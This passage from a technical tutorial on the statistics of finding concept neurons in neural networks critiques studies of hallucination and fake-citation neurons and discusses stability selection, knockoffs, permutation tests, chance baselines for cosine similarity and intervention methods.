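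- **Correlated partners.** For each selected neuron, find the highest absolute correlation with any neuron outside the list. More than about 30% of neurons with a partner above 0.7 is a warning sign.
- **Bootstrap overlap.** Repeat the selection on at least five resamples, drawn with replacement, and compare the lists by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. An average below 0.7 is a warning sign.
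- **Sparse–dense agreement.** Train a ridge probe, take equally many of its highest-weighted neurons, and count how many of the L1 neurons are among them. Less than half is a warning sign.
- **Control intervention.** Compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with the effect of changing random neurons from the same layers.
- **Overlap across datasets and models.** Repeat the search on other data and models. An average Jaccard similarity near zero is a warning sign.

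The study presents these thresholds as rules of thumb. The table gives its results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | AUROC | Neurons with a correlated partner | Bootstrap overlap | Sparse–dense agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The detection result replicated, although only weakly on NQ-Open. MedGemma gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 using two to seven neurons. The study reports larger gains than the original on two datasets, but it measures these as AUROC above 0.5, while Gao and colleagues measured accuracy above that of random neurons. In balanced accuracy, Gemma scored 71% on TriviaQA, compared with 77% in the original.

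The results crossed every threshold warning that the set of neurons may not be unique. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlated partner. Two lists of ten neurons with a Jaccard similarity of 0.47 share only about six neurons, even though these lists came from overlapping data. Two bootstrap resamples share about 40% of the original examples.

### Copies of the concept or shared confound variance

The study attributes the 19 correlated neurons to L1 picking representatives from clusters, which is very likely right. But the diagnostic can't show what the members of a cluster have in common. In the running example, it would flag every confound neuron and none of the five concept neurons. It would also flag a concept that many neurons encode strongly.

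The published numbers give a partial answer. If two neurons are related only through the label, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with the label. For two concept neurons, this is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2. For the product to exceed 0.7, at least one neuron must correlate with the label at 0.84 or more. If activations are roughly normal and the classes balanced, that neuron alone would have an AUROC of about 0.98. The whole probe reached an AUROC of only 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on NQ-Open, so the 11 flagged neurons on those datasets must be related to their partners through something besides the label.

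That something might be close to the concept, such as a graded uncertainty signal that only partly predicts errors, or it might be the topic, the length of the answer or the rarity of a name. Computing the correlations separately within true and false answers would remove the label's contribution. In case B, this lowers the correlation between two concept neurons to zero and leaves the correlation between confound neurons at 0.94. Distinguishing uncertainty from topic would still require topic labels.

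The weak agreement between the sparse and dense probes is ambiguous in the same way. A ridge probe spreads its weight over a group of correlated neurons whether the group encodes the concept or a confound, so low agreement indicates only that such groups exist.

### What the interventions add

On 500 TriviaQA questions, the unmodified Gemma answered 49.6% correctly. Setting the nine selected neurons to zero lowered this to 47.2%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 49.0%. With random neurons from the same layers, accuracy was 48.2%, so more than half of the drop from suppression also occurred with random neurons. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by one percentage point more, or about five questions.

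The study reports a highly significant effect (*p* < 0.001), but its test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with suppressing random neurons. On BioASQ, suppressing seven selected neurons in MedGemma lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 50.4%. Since random neurons moved accuracy by 1.8 points, a drop of 0.9 points is weak evidence that the selected ones are special.

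Removing the neurons lowered accuracy, which also fits poorly with their name, since removing neurons that cause false answers might be expected to raise it. The study's judge counts an explicit refusal as wrong, so a model that guesses less would lose some lucky guesses. That explanation fits the over-compliance account, but slight general damage would produce the same drop. The study didn't measure the models' other abilities and names this as the most important follow-up.

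Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, its TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and its BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list shared three. The study reports a *p*-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ for the four-neuron overlap, calculated against random draws from all 348,160 features. This null hypothesis is easy to reject, because any signal the two datasets share, including the form of the questions, would make the lists overlap more than random draws would.

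Probes also transferred between datasets that shared no selected neurons. The NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. A useful signal therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, and each search picks out a few of them. The study concludes that the neurons it selected are predictive and have some causal effect but don't uniquely locate hallucination.

### Stability selection

Bootstrap overlap measures how much a list changes but doesn't produce a better one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned repeated selection into a method:

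1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Run any selection method on that half.
3. Repeat about 100 times and record how often each neuron is selected.
4. Keep the neurons whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

They illustrated it on a dataset much like the running example, with 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so that only those six could be related to the response. Along the Lasso's path, three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes, and the penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. Ranking genes by selection frequency put four of the six unshuffled genes first. A *randomised Lasso*, which also gives each gene a random penalty on every run, put all six first.

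The method comes with a bound on false selections. If the selection method returns *q* of the *p* neurons on average, the expected number *V* of noise neurons on the final list satisfies

E(*V*) ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1) *p*).

If a noise neuron is selected on one half of the data with probability θ, it is selected on both halves with probability θ², because the halves contain different examples. A neuron that reaches the threshold π over all halves must be selected on both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs, which happens with probability at most θ²/(2π − 1). If all noise neurons are equally likely to be selected and the method is no worse than guessing, θ is at most *q*/*p*. Summing over at most *p* noise neurons gives the bound.

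For *p* = 4,000, it works out as follows.

| Threshold π | *q* = 10 | *q* = 28 | *q* = 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

A researcher who takes the 56 neurons with the highest t-scores on each half and keeps those that recur in 90% of halves should therefore expect at most one false selection. In case A, this procedure usually returns all five concept neurons. The expected number of noise neurons it returns is far below one, so the bound is quite conservative.

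In case B, the same procedure usually returns none of the concept neurons, because confound neurons fill nearly all 56 places on most halves. Each of the 400 confound neurons has a 14% chance of a place, and on average about one has favourable enough noise to be selected in 90% of halves. The final list would typically contain one confound neuron or be empty.

The bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only neurons unrelated to the label. Faletto and Bien show that it requires each of these noise neurons to have a selection probability of at most *q*/*p*, but the probabilities needn't be equal. Here *q*/*p* is 1.4%, a tenth of a confound neuron's 14% selection probability.

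### When copies split the vote

Using the Lasso instead of t-scores changes the outcome in case B. On most halves the Lasso selects a confound neuron first, but a different one each time, so no single confound neuron is likely to be selected often. The concept neurons have few substitutes, so they probably recur more often.

Faletto and Bien describe this *vote splitting* as a defect. In a simulation with 200 examples, ten close copies of an important hidden variable were each selected less often than many weaker variables, and the resulting predictions were worse. They fix this by grouping correlated features beforehand and counting how often the method selects at least one member of a group. This is sensible for prediction, but in case B it would bring the confound back, because the method selects at least one of the confound's 400 neurons in nearly every half.

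Vote splitting therefore helps find the concept only when many neurons carry the confound. If a single neuron carried it, nearly every half-sample would select that neuron, because it would correlate with the label more strongly than any concept neuron does. High stability is evidence that a neuron was not selected by chance, but it does not rule out a confound. A confound that correlates with the label in the whole sample also does so in nearly every half of it.

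### Neurons for false citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, applied stability selection to a related problem. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write references on 50 computer science topics from memory, then checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) against a database and web searches. They measured the contribution of all 1,769,472 feed-forward neurons as Gao and colleagues did, averaging over the tokens of one field.

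For each field they fitted an elastic net to 20 random half-samples, kept neurons with a selection frequency above 60%, and then kept only those with positive weights. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. (No neuron passed when they shuffled the labels.)

Chen and colleagues state that the expected number of false selections is well below one. With these numbers, the bound on that expected number is *q*²/353,894, where *q* is the average number of neurons selected in a half-sample, so it stays below one if *q* is less than 595. For titles, *q* must be at least 0.6 × 224, or about 134, so the bound is at least 0.05.

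The claim is therefore plausible, but it relies on assumptions that may fail here. The paper describes neighbouring neurons as highly correlated, so it is doubtful that all noise neurons are equally likely to be selected. Twenty half-samples also give only rough frequencies, since a neuron with a true frequency of 50% would exceed the 60% threshold about 13% of the time. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers 100 enough in most situations. The original theorem concerns all possible half-samples, but *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduces a variant that draws the halves in complementary pairs, and its bound holds for any number of pairs.

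The interventions gave mixed results. The table gives the percentage of references with a correct field, before and after changing that field's own neurons.

| Field | Unmodified | Neurons set to zero | Activations multiplied by 4 | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
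| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplification made every field worse, but the effect wasn't always specific to the targeted field. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 also reduced correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general disruption than a title mechanism. Suppression clearly raised accuracy only for titles and authors, and it lowered accuracy for years and venues.

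Each condition used at most 100 references, so the 6.5-point gain for titles is at most six or seven references. The random control lost 16 points on titles, which is surprisingly large for so few neurons out of 1.8 million. The drop may reflect noise in the test, and it makes the selected neurons look better by comparison.

### Knockoffs

Stability selection limits the number of false selections. Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false selections on the list, suits a search that may return a hundred features. *Knockoffs* do this by giving each feature an artificial decoy. The decoys correlate with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but researchers generate them without using the labels, so they contain no information about the label beyond what the real features contain.

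The researcher then trains one L1 probe on the real features and decoys together and computes, for each feature,

*W_j* = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its decoy|.

If a feature adds nothing about the label, swapping it with its decoy makes no difference, so *W_j* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with *W* below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless features have *W* above *t*. The *knockoff+* rule picks the smallest *t* for which

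(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*,

where *q* is now the target false discovery rate, and selects every feature with *W* ≥ *t*.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M. The labels marked 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With *q* = 0.1, the rule selected 129 of the 512 latents tested. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a *W* below the negative threshold, and about 13 of the 129 selections could be false.

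The guarantee requires decoys that match the full joint distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the estimated covariance, which assumes normality, although he states in one place that the method does not. SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest *W* was active on only 5% of sentences, while its Gaussian decoy varies on all of them. The decoys match the averages and correlations, so the error rate may still be roughly right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

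Estimating the covariance also takes more examples than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. Choosing them without the labels doesn't bias the test, but it can leave out a rare latent that encodes the concept of interest. The running example, with 200 examples and 4,000 neurons, would need a much stricter filter. At *q* = 0.1, the ratio also can't fall to 0.1 with fewer than ten selected features, so knockoff+ could never return just the five concept neurons.

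Enkhbayar reads the result as showing that about 25% of the tested latents carry real information about sentiment and 75% don't. The result doesn't show that the 75% carry none, because an informative latent can miss the threshold for lack of data. Correlated latents are especially likely to miss it, since a latent that the others nearly determine gets a decoy almost identical to itself. Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative *W* as misleading, but under this method a useless latent should come out negative half the time.

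Like stability selection, knockoffs don't guarantee that the selected features are free of confounds. A false discovery here is a feature that adds no information about the label once the other features are known. In case B, a latent for the confound does add information, so it would count as a true discovery. So would the full-stop latent that helped separate ChatGPT's text from human text.

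## Testing a selection against chance and against the confound

Stability selection and knockoffs limit the number of useless features in a selection. A researcher still has to show that the selected features predict the concept, usually by comparing their accuracy with a baseline. This comparison can mislead because of how the researcher computes the accuracy or what the baseline leaves out.

### Selecting on all the data

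Suppose every neuron in the running example holds only noise. We rank the 4,000 neurons by t-score on all 200 examples, keep the top 20, and run tenfold cross-validation on a probe that weights those 20 by difference in means. The cross-validated accuracy is about 82%, although the probe would get 50% on new examples. With the top five neurons it is about 70%, and with the top 100 about 94%.

This happens because each of the 20 neurons has a chance gap of about 0.44 between the class averages, which is why it ranked highly. The examples in each test fold helped create that gap, so it usually appears in that fold too. *Genetic variants and their interactions in disease risk prediction* calls this *selection bias*, which occurs when the cross-validation covers the classifier's training but not the earlier choice of features.

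The correct procedure puts the selection inside the cross-validation:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, carry out every step that learns from the data, including confound regression, the ranking of neurons, and the choice of layer, penalty and *k*. To choose *k*, run a second, inner cross-validation within these folds.
3. Train the probe on the chosen neurons and predict the fold that was set aside.
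4. Repeat for every fold and average the accuracies.

If the selection is repeated in each cross-validation fold using only the training data, accuracy on pure noise is about 50%. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* ranks genes by F-statistic separately in each fold. Because each fold produces its own list, the accuracy measures the selection procedure rather than any one list. The researcher then runs the procedure once more on all the data to get the final list.

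Tuning a classifier on the data used to estimate its error leaks information into the estimate, as selecting neurons on that data does. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets with no difference between the classes, chose each classifier's settings to minimise its cross-validated error, and compared that error with the error on independent data. According to *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Varma and Simon demonstrated that nested cross-validation corrects this bias. The same paper warns against trying many kinds of classifier and reporting only the best, which in its study meant the best of 124 variants. Nested cross-validation could in theory cover that choice too, but the paper considers this computationally demanding and hard to interpret.

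Selecting features on data that includes the test examples sometimes inflates the score only slightly. *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification* selected 19 metabolites on a complete dataset and got an AUROC of 0.910. Repeating the selection inside each training fold gave 0.901. A baseline without any selection already reached 0.895, so the leak had little room to raise the score. The bias is largest when the signal is weak and there are many candidates, as in a search through a whole network.

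### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows what a procedure returns when the labels mean nothing. Shuffle the labels, rerun the whole selection, and record a statistic *T*, such as the nested accuracy or the best neuron's correlation with the label. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with *T* at least as large as the observed value) / (*B* + 1).

The added 1s count the observed labelling as one of the possible ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1).

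If we shuffle the labels only after selecting a neuron, the test greatly overstates significance. In the noise-only dataset, the best of the 4,000 neurons has a correlation of about 0.27 with the label. For a single fixed neuron, shuffled labels give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.07, so 0.27 appears to have a p-value of about 0.0001. If we repeat the search for every shuffle, the best neuron typically reaches 0.27 again, and the p-value is usually unremarkable.

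When the test repeats the search on each shuffled dataset, a small p-value rules out chance, including chance from the search itself, but it doesn't rule out a confound. In case B, the top neurons are confound neurons with a correlation of about 0.6, far above the 0.27 that shuffled labels produce, so the test gives the smallest possible p-value. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything else, including the confound. The real positives include 80 examples with *c* = +1, but a shuffled set of positives includes about 50. Because the shuffled datasets aren't confounded, they don't measure how high a neuron scores when it follows the confound and ignores the concept.

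In case B, the rejection is correct, but it shows only that the activations predict the label. More shuffles or a stricter threshold won't help.

### Shuffling within confound groups

If the confound has labels, we can shuffle the concept labels only among examples with the same value of *c*. Every shuffled dataset then keeps the 80-to-20 split, and the class averages on a confound neuron still differ by 6. Ranking by t-score picks five confound neurons on the real labels and on every shuffled version, and a probe on them gets about 80% each time. The p-value is therefore large, which is correct because the selected neurons encode the confound.

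The within-group shuffle should be paired with the within-group score. Ranking neurons by the ordinary t-score would make this test miss the real concept neurons too, because they score about 7 while confound neurons reach 10 in every shuffle. Ranking by the within-group difference gives the concept neurons t-scores of about 5.7, while the best neuron in a shuffled dataset reaches about 4.

This null rules out chance and the labelled confound, but not other confounds that vary within the groups. Like the within-group comparison, it needs examples where the label and the confound disagree.

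With minimal pairs, each pair is its own group, so shuffling means randomly choosing whether to swap the two members of each pair. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, uses this as one of three nulls. It randomly flips the sign of each pair's activation difference and averages the results, which preserves the pairs, the scale and the estimator. According to the paper, the resulting direction can still be aligned with the real one.

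A sign-flipped vector usually overlaps with the real one because both are averages of the same differences, which consist mostly of noise. In the running example of 100 pairs, if 55 signs stay and 45 flip, a tenth of that noise does not cancel, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.1. The typical size of this similarity is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 16 pairs it would be 0.25, and steering with the null vector could produce a weak version of the real effect.

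### Control tasks and random neurons

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its inputs. John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed this in 2019 with *control tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, a control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the tags only by memorising which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

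High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn the task rather than from what the representation encodes. Selectivity is no better than shuffled labels at detecting a confound, because its control labels are also random and so unrelated to the confound.

Comparing the selected neurons with random ones tests whether nearly any set would work as well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, did this for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical English. They took 50,000 sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or reordering words. They selected units with an L1 probe on the activations of all layers at once, refitted a ridge probe on those units, and compared it with probes on random subsets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws.

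Even the random subsets of units detected grammatical errors in a separate benchmark, so the information is widely spread. The selected units did better, by a margin that grew as fewer units were used, and about ten units were enough for a good probe. These results support the claim that some units carry more of the signal than others, but not that only those units carry it.

Random sets of equal size are easy to beat if the selected neurons differ from most neurons in some way other than encoding the concept. In case B, five random neurons include at least one confound neuron 41% of the time. Sets that include one classify about 80% of examples correctly and the others about 50%, for an average of 62%. A list of five confound neurons scores 80%, well above that average. But if we match the random neurons to the list by variance, they are all confound neurons too, and the advantage disappears.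 Matching by layer is also sensible, because some layers are more informative about almost everything.

The researcher should also check where the list ranks among the random sets, not only how it compares with their average. Here 41% of the unmatched sets do as well as the confound list, so the p-value would be large even against unmatched sets. With 30 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03.

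### Randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formally tests the trained network against untrained ones. It repeats the analysis on many randomised networks and counts how many do as well as the trained network. The p-value has the same form as for shuffled labels.

Probes for sentiment in film reviews clearly beat guessing on 1,000 sentences at every layer of the trained BERT. But they were not significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. At the usual 5% level, this means at least five of the random copies did as well at each layer. The trained model's advantage tended to be larger in later layers, so the lack of a significant difference may partly reflect limited statistical power.

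For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, the other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through a random network.

The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised only the later blocks. A ridge probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. This fell to about 38% at the last layer with random blocks, but rose slightly with the trained blocks. In the last layers, the probe's result for the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above those for the random ones.

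These nulls test whether training, or training a particular part, adds anything. Whether they control for a confound depends on whether the network has to learn to compute it. A random network receives different words for French and German, so a probe on it can probably tell the languages apart and reach about 80% in case B, which means the baseline includes the confound. But a learned confound, such as the sentiment of a passage, would be stronger in the trained network and would pass the test along with the concept.

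### Subtracting a nuisance baseline

When the possible confounds are known but numerous, a researcher can measure what they predict together. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses this idea to look for *contamination*, which means that a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The "concept" is whether the model has seen a question before. The confounds are all the ways in which the suspect questions differ as text from the reference questions, which the model has presumably not seen. The basic test has five steps:

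1. Record the activations for every question at each layer, at the last token before the answer.
2. At each layer, train a ridge probe to separate suspect from reference questions, and measure its balanced accuracy on held-out folds.
3. Train the same kind of probe on *nuisance* features alone. These include averaged token embeddings, character sequences, length, punctuation, and how probable the text is under a different model.
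4. Subtract the nuisance accuracy from the accuracy at each layer to get the *excess separability*, and take the largest value over the layers as *T*.
5. Shuffle the labels, recompute *T*, including the maximum over layers, and calculate the permutation p-value.

Taking the maximum again in every shuffle accounts for the search over layers. Refitting every probe for every shuffle would be slow, but ridge regression allows a shortcut. For training activations *X* and labels *y*, the prediction for a held-out example *x* is

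*x* · (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*,

which is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the activations and λ but not on the labels. We can therefore compute them once for every held-out example, store them in a matrix Π, and get the predictions of a refitted probe for any shuffled labels by multiplying Π by those labels.

With 1,000 questions per set and 2,048 dimensions, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to build Π and 1.2 milliseconds per shuffle, or 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. He estimates that refitting for each of those shuffles would take 1.9 hours. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions aren't linear in the labels. It also doesn't work if the researcher uses the labels to select neurons or tune λ, because those choices change with every shuffle. A t-score ranking is fast enough to repeat in full for each shuffle.

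Braun rejects this basic test based on his own simulations. The table shows how often each statistic indicated contamination in simulated data that had none, as the number of nuisance features grew. The nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

| | 96 nuisance features | 400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, nothing subtracted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest excess over layers | 3% | 53% | 99% |
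| Contrast between layers | 2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy of the nuisance classifier | 65% | 61% | 57% |

With more features and the same number of examples, the nuisance classifier learns the text differences less well. Its accuracy falls, so the excess rises, and the increase looks like contamination. Shuffling doesn't correct this because both classifiers drop to about 50% on shuffled labels, so their difference is near zero however poor the nuisance classifier is. Like plain shuffling, the test therefore can't rule out that text differences explain the result.

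His replacement compares layers using a weighted sum of their accuracies. The weights sum to zero, so the nuisance accuracy, which is the same for every layer, cancels. Text differences can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. To estimate this effect separately, he splits the reference questions in two by a surface property and probes that split at every layer, then subtracts the result. In simulations, this kept the false positive rate between about 3% and 8%.

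He found no contamination in real models. On text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training corpus, the nuisance classifier was close to chance and all four comparisons were null. On a published test set that splits Wikipedia text by date, the nuisance classifier reached about 85.5% without access to the model, and the protocol returned no verdict.

The last test used a model whose developers had deliberately put a random part of a benchmark into its training data, 7 or 50 times. One of four comparisons gave *p* = 0.0075, but it was with 7 copies, and a real effect should be stronger with 50. The subtracted profile was also an estimate, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much between random splits as the null distribution did. Including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

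For a concept search, the most useful part is probably the nuisance accuracy. In case B, the language label alone would give about 80%, so a probe that reaches 80% is weak evidence of the concept. The contrast between layers is harder to reuse because it tests how a signal changes with depth and doesn't identify which neurons in a layer carry it.

Braun also recommends running the complete procedure on two random halves of the reference set, about 20 times. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This takes little work and can catch a leak anywhere in the analysis, including the selection leak described above.

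### Probes trained on the wrong examples

*Probing the Probes* tests how well a probe can classify a concept when none of its training images contain that concept. The experiments use ResNet50, an image classifier. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They ran it on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives. Then they trained a second probe to separate the false positives from ordinary negatives.

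On the original task, the second probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions of two related objects, a sink and a toilet. The researchers conclude that the ordinary probes rely substantially on spurious correlations, such as the one between roads and cars.

These two numbers are not enough to support that conclusion. If a probe in case A uses only the five concept neurons, its false positives are negatives in which noise raises those neurons' activations. With enough examples, a second probe trained on these false positives would learn to weight the same five neurons, and would classify the concept well without any spurious feature. Part of the cosine similarity also comes from the 50 ordinary negatives that both probes share. Two difference-in-means vectors computed from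 pure noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 if they share their negatives.

The other measurements are stronger evidence. The paper proposes *hard accuracy*, the probe's accuracy after replacing each test image's background with a random one, and a *segmentation score*, the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from the region containing the object. The table gives both for several kinds of probe. Chance is 50% for the two accuracies.

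| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference in means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained to match the object's outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every image position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline, same weights at every image position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Ordinary probes lose most of their advantage over guessing when the background no longer helps. Some of the loss may come from the network handling pasted backgrounds poorly, which would lower every row. But the probes trained on outlines fall much less, so the background must account for a good part of the difference. The equivalent test in the running example makes *c* independent of the label in the test set. A probe on the confound neurons then falls from 80% to 50%, while one on the concept neurons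 stays at 87%.

The third measure, *augmentation robustness*, is less useful on its own. It measures how little of the change in activations lies along the probe's direction when someone flips an image or turns it grey. Nearly all the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction in 4,000 dimensions would score about 0.99 because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. A direction unrelated to the image can therefore score well.

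### How large a cosine similarity chance produces

Researchers often compare two directions by cosine similarity, for example to check whether a concept direction is distinct from a confound or whether two concepts share a representation. To interpret the similarity, they need to know what it would be for unrelated directions.

The cosine between two independent random directions with no preferred orientation has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for 4,000 dimensions. Rotating the space so that the second vector points along the first axis doesn't change the cosine, which is then the first coordinate of the other unit vector. That vector's *d* squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026)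 derives the full distribution and treats three standard deviations as the threshold for significance, which would be about 0.047 here.

*Axis Tour* (2024) states that a related version of this result requires that no single coordinate dominate the inner product. Real activations often violate this condition. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the similarity between text and image steering vectors with 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for one of its models. In the middle layers of that model, two random activations from the same modality already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. This makes 0.016 a doubtful baseline, but it doesn't prove that the steering vectors' similarities are inflated, because subtracting two class averages removes whatever all the activations have in common.

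Case A shows how far off the yardstick can be. Suppose we compute difference-in-means vectors for two unrelated concepts, each from its own 200 examples. Each vector has three parts:

- The concept's own neurons contribute a length of about 2.2.
- Sampling noise over 4,000 neurons contributes a length of about 8.9.
- The chance imbalance in *c* shifts all 400 confound neurons together, typically by 0.7 each, which contributes a length of about 14.

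The first two parts of one vector are almost perpendicular to those of the other, but the third parts lie along the same line. The cosine between the vectors therefore has a magnitude of about 14.1² / (14.1² + 8.9² + 2.2²), or 0.7. Its sign depends on which way each sample happened to be unbalanced. With a standard deviation of 0.016, this cosine is 44 standard deviations from zero, even though the two concepts are unrelated.

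The correction is to compare with random vectors that vary in the same way as the activations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The inner product of two independent vectors with covariance Σ has variance tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and each vector's squared length averages tr(Σ). The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore roughly

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ).

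If every direction has the same variance, this standard deviation reduces to 1/√*d*. Otherwise it is larger, and one over its square is an effective number of dimensions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) makes the same point for word embeddings that have been centred but not whitened. The running example has 4,000 dimensions but an effective dimension of about 2, which would give a standard deviation of 0.7. The approximation is poor when one direction dominates, because the vectors' lengths then vary a lot. It is better to draw pairs of random vectors with covariance Σ and record their cosines.

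| Null for the cosine | Standard deviation | An observed 0.7, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in 4,000 dimensions | 0.016 | 44 |
| Random directions among the top eight principal components | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Random vectors with the activations' covariance | 0.48 | 1.5 |

Under the last null, nearly one in five pairs has a cosine with an absolute value above 0.7. The middle row uses the same kind of random direction as a second null in *SteerCheck*. This null is easy to compute, but the choice of eight components is arbitrary.

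Estimating Σ from 200 examples is unreliable, but the estimate needs no labels, so a researcher can use activations from any large body of similar text. Shuffling the labels separately in each sample and recomputing both vectors gives nearly the same null without estimating Σ, since every shuffle produces a new chance imbalance. A third option is to pair each vector with other real vectors. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) reports the average difference between a vector's cosine with its proper partner and its cosine with a randomly chosen one. For concept directions, the random partners could be the directions of unrelated concepts from the same layer.

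The researcher can also keep the simple null and change the measure. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on a test for social bias in word embeddings, argues that high-variance directions dominate cosine similarity, and it whitens the embeddings before comparing them. In case A, whitening with the true covariance reduces the confound's part of each vector about a hundredfold, and the typical cosine returns to about 0.016. When the covariance is estimated from few examples, whitening needs shrinkage, as it does for probes.

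None of these corrections fixes case B. If both concepts agree with the confound on 80% of their examples, the confound adds a component of length 120 to each vector, and their cosine is about 0.99. Random vectors with the right covariance almost never reach that value, so even the corrected test indicates a strong relationship between two unrelated concepts. The vectors have to come from balanced samples or within-group differences before their cosine can show whether the concepts are related.

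## Testing a selection by changing the activations

A list of neurons can beat every baseline even if the model never uses those neurons. To find out whether it does, researchers *intervene* by changing the neurons' activations while the model runs and comparing the output with the model's normal output.

An intervention can show that the units are *necessary*, if the behaviour fails without them, or *sufficient*, if setting only those units to the right values produces it. Neither result shows that they are *unique*, since other units might have the same effect. If a network holds many copies of a signal, removing a few copies changes nothing, so no small set is necessary even though the model depends on the signal.

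### Ways to change the units

| Change to the selected units | What a clear effect supports | What a lack of effect leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | The output needs the units to have roughly normal values | Other units may carry the same signal |
| Set to their average over many inputs | The output depends on how the units vary between inputs | Other units may carry the same signal |
| Multiply by a factor | The output responds to the units' size | The model may respond only within a narrow range |
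| Swap in the values from another input | The units carry enough of the difference between the two inputs to change the output | The rest of the activations may outweigh them |
| Add a direction | Pushing the activations this way can produce the behaviour | The push may be too weak, or at the wrong layer |

The first two test necessity, and the last two test sufficiency. Scaling can test necessity with a factor below 1 or sufficiency with a factor above 1.

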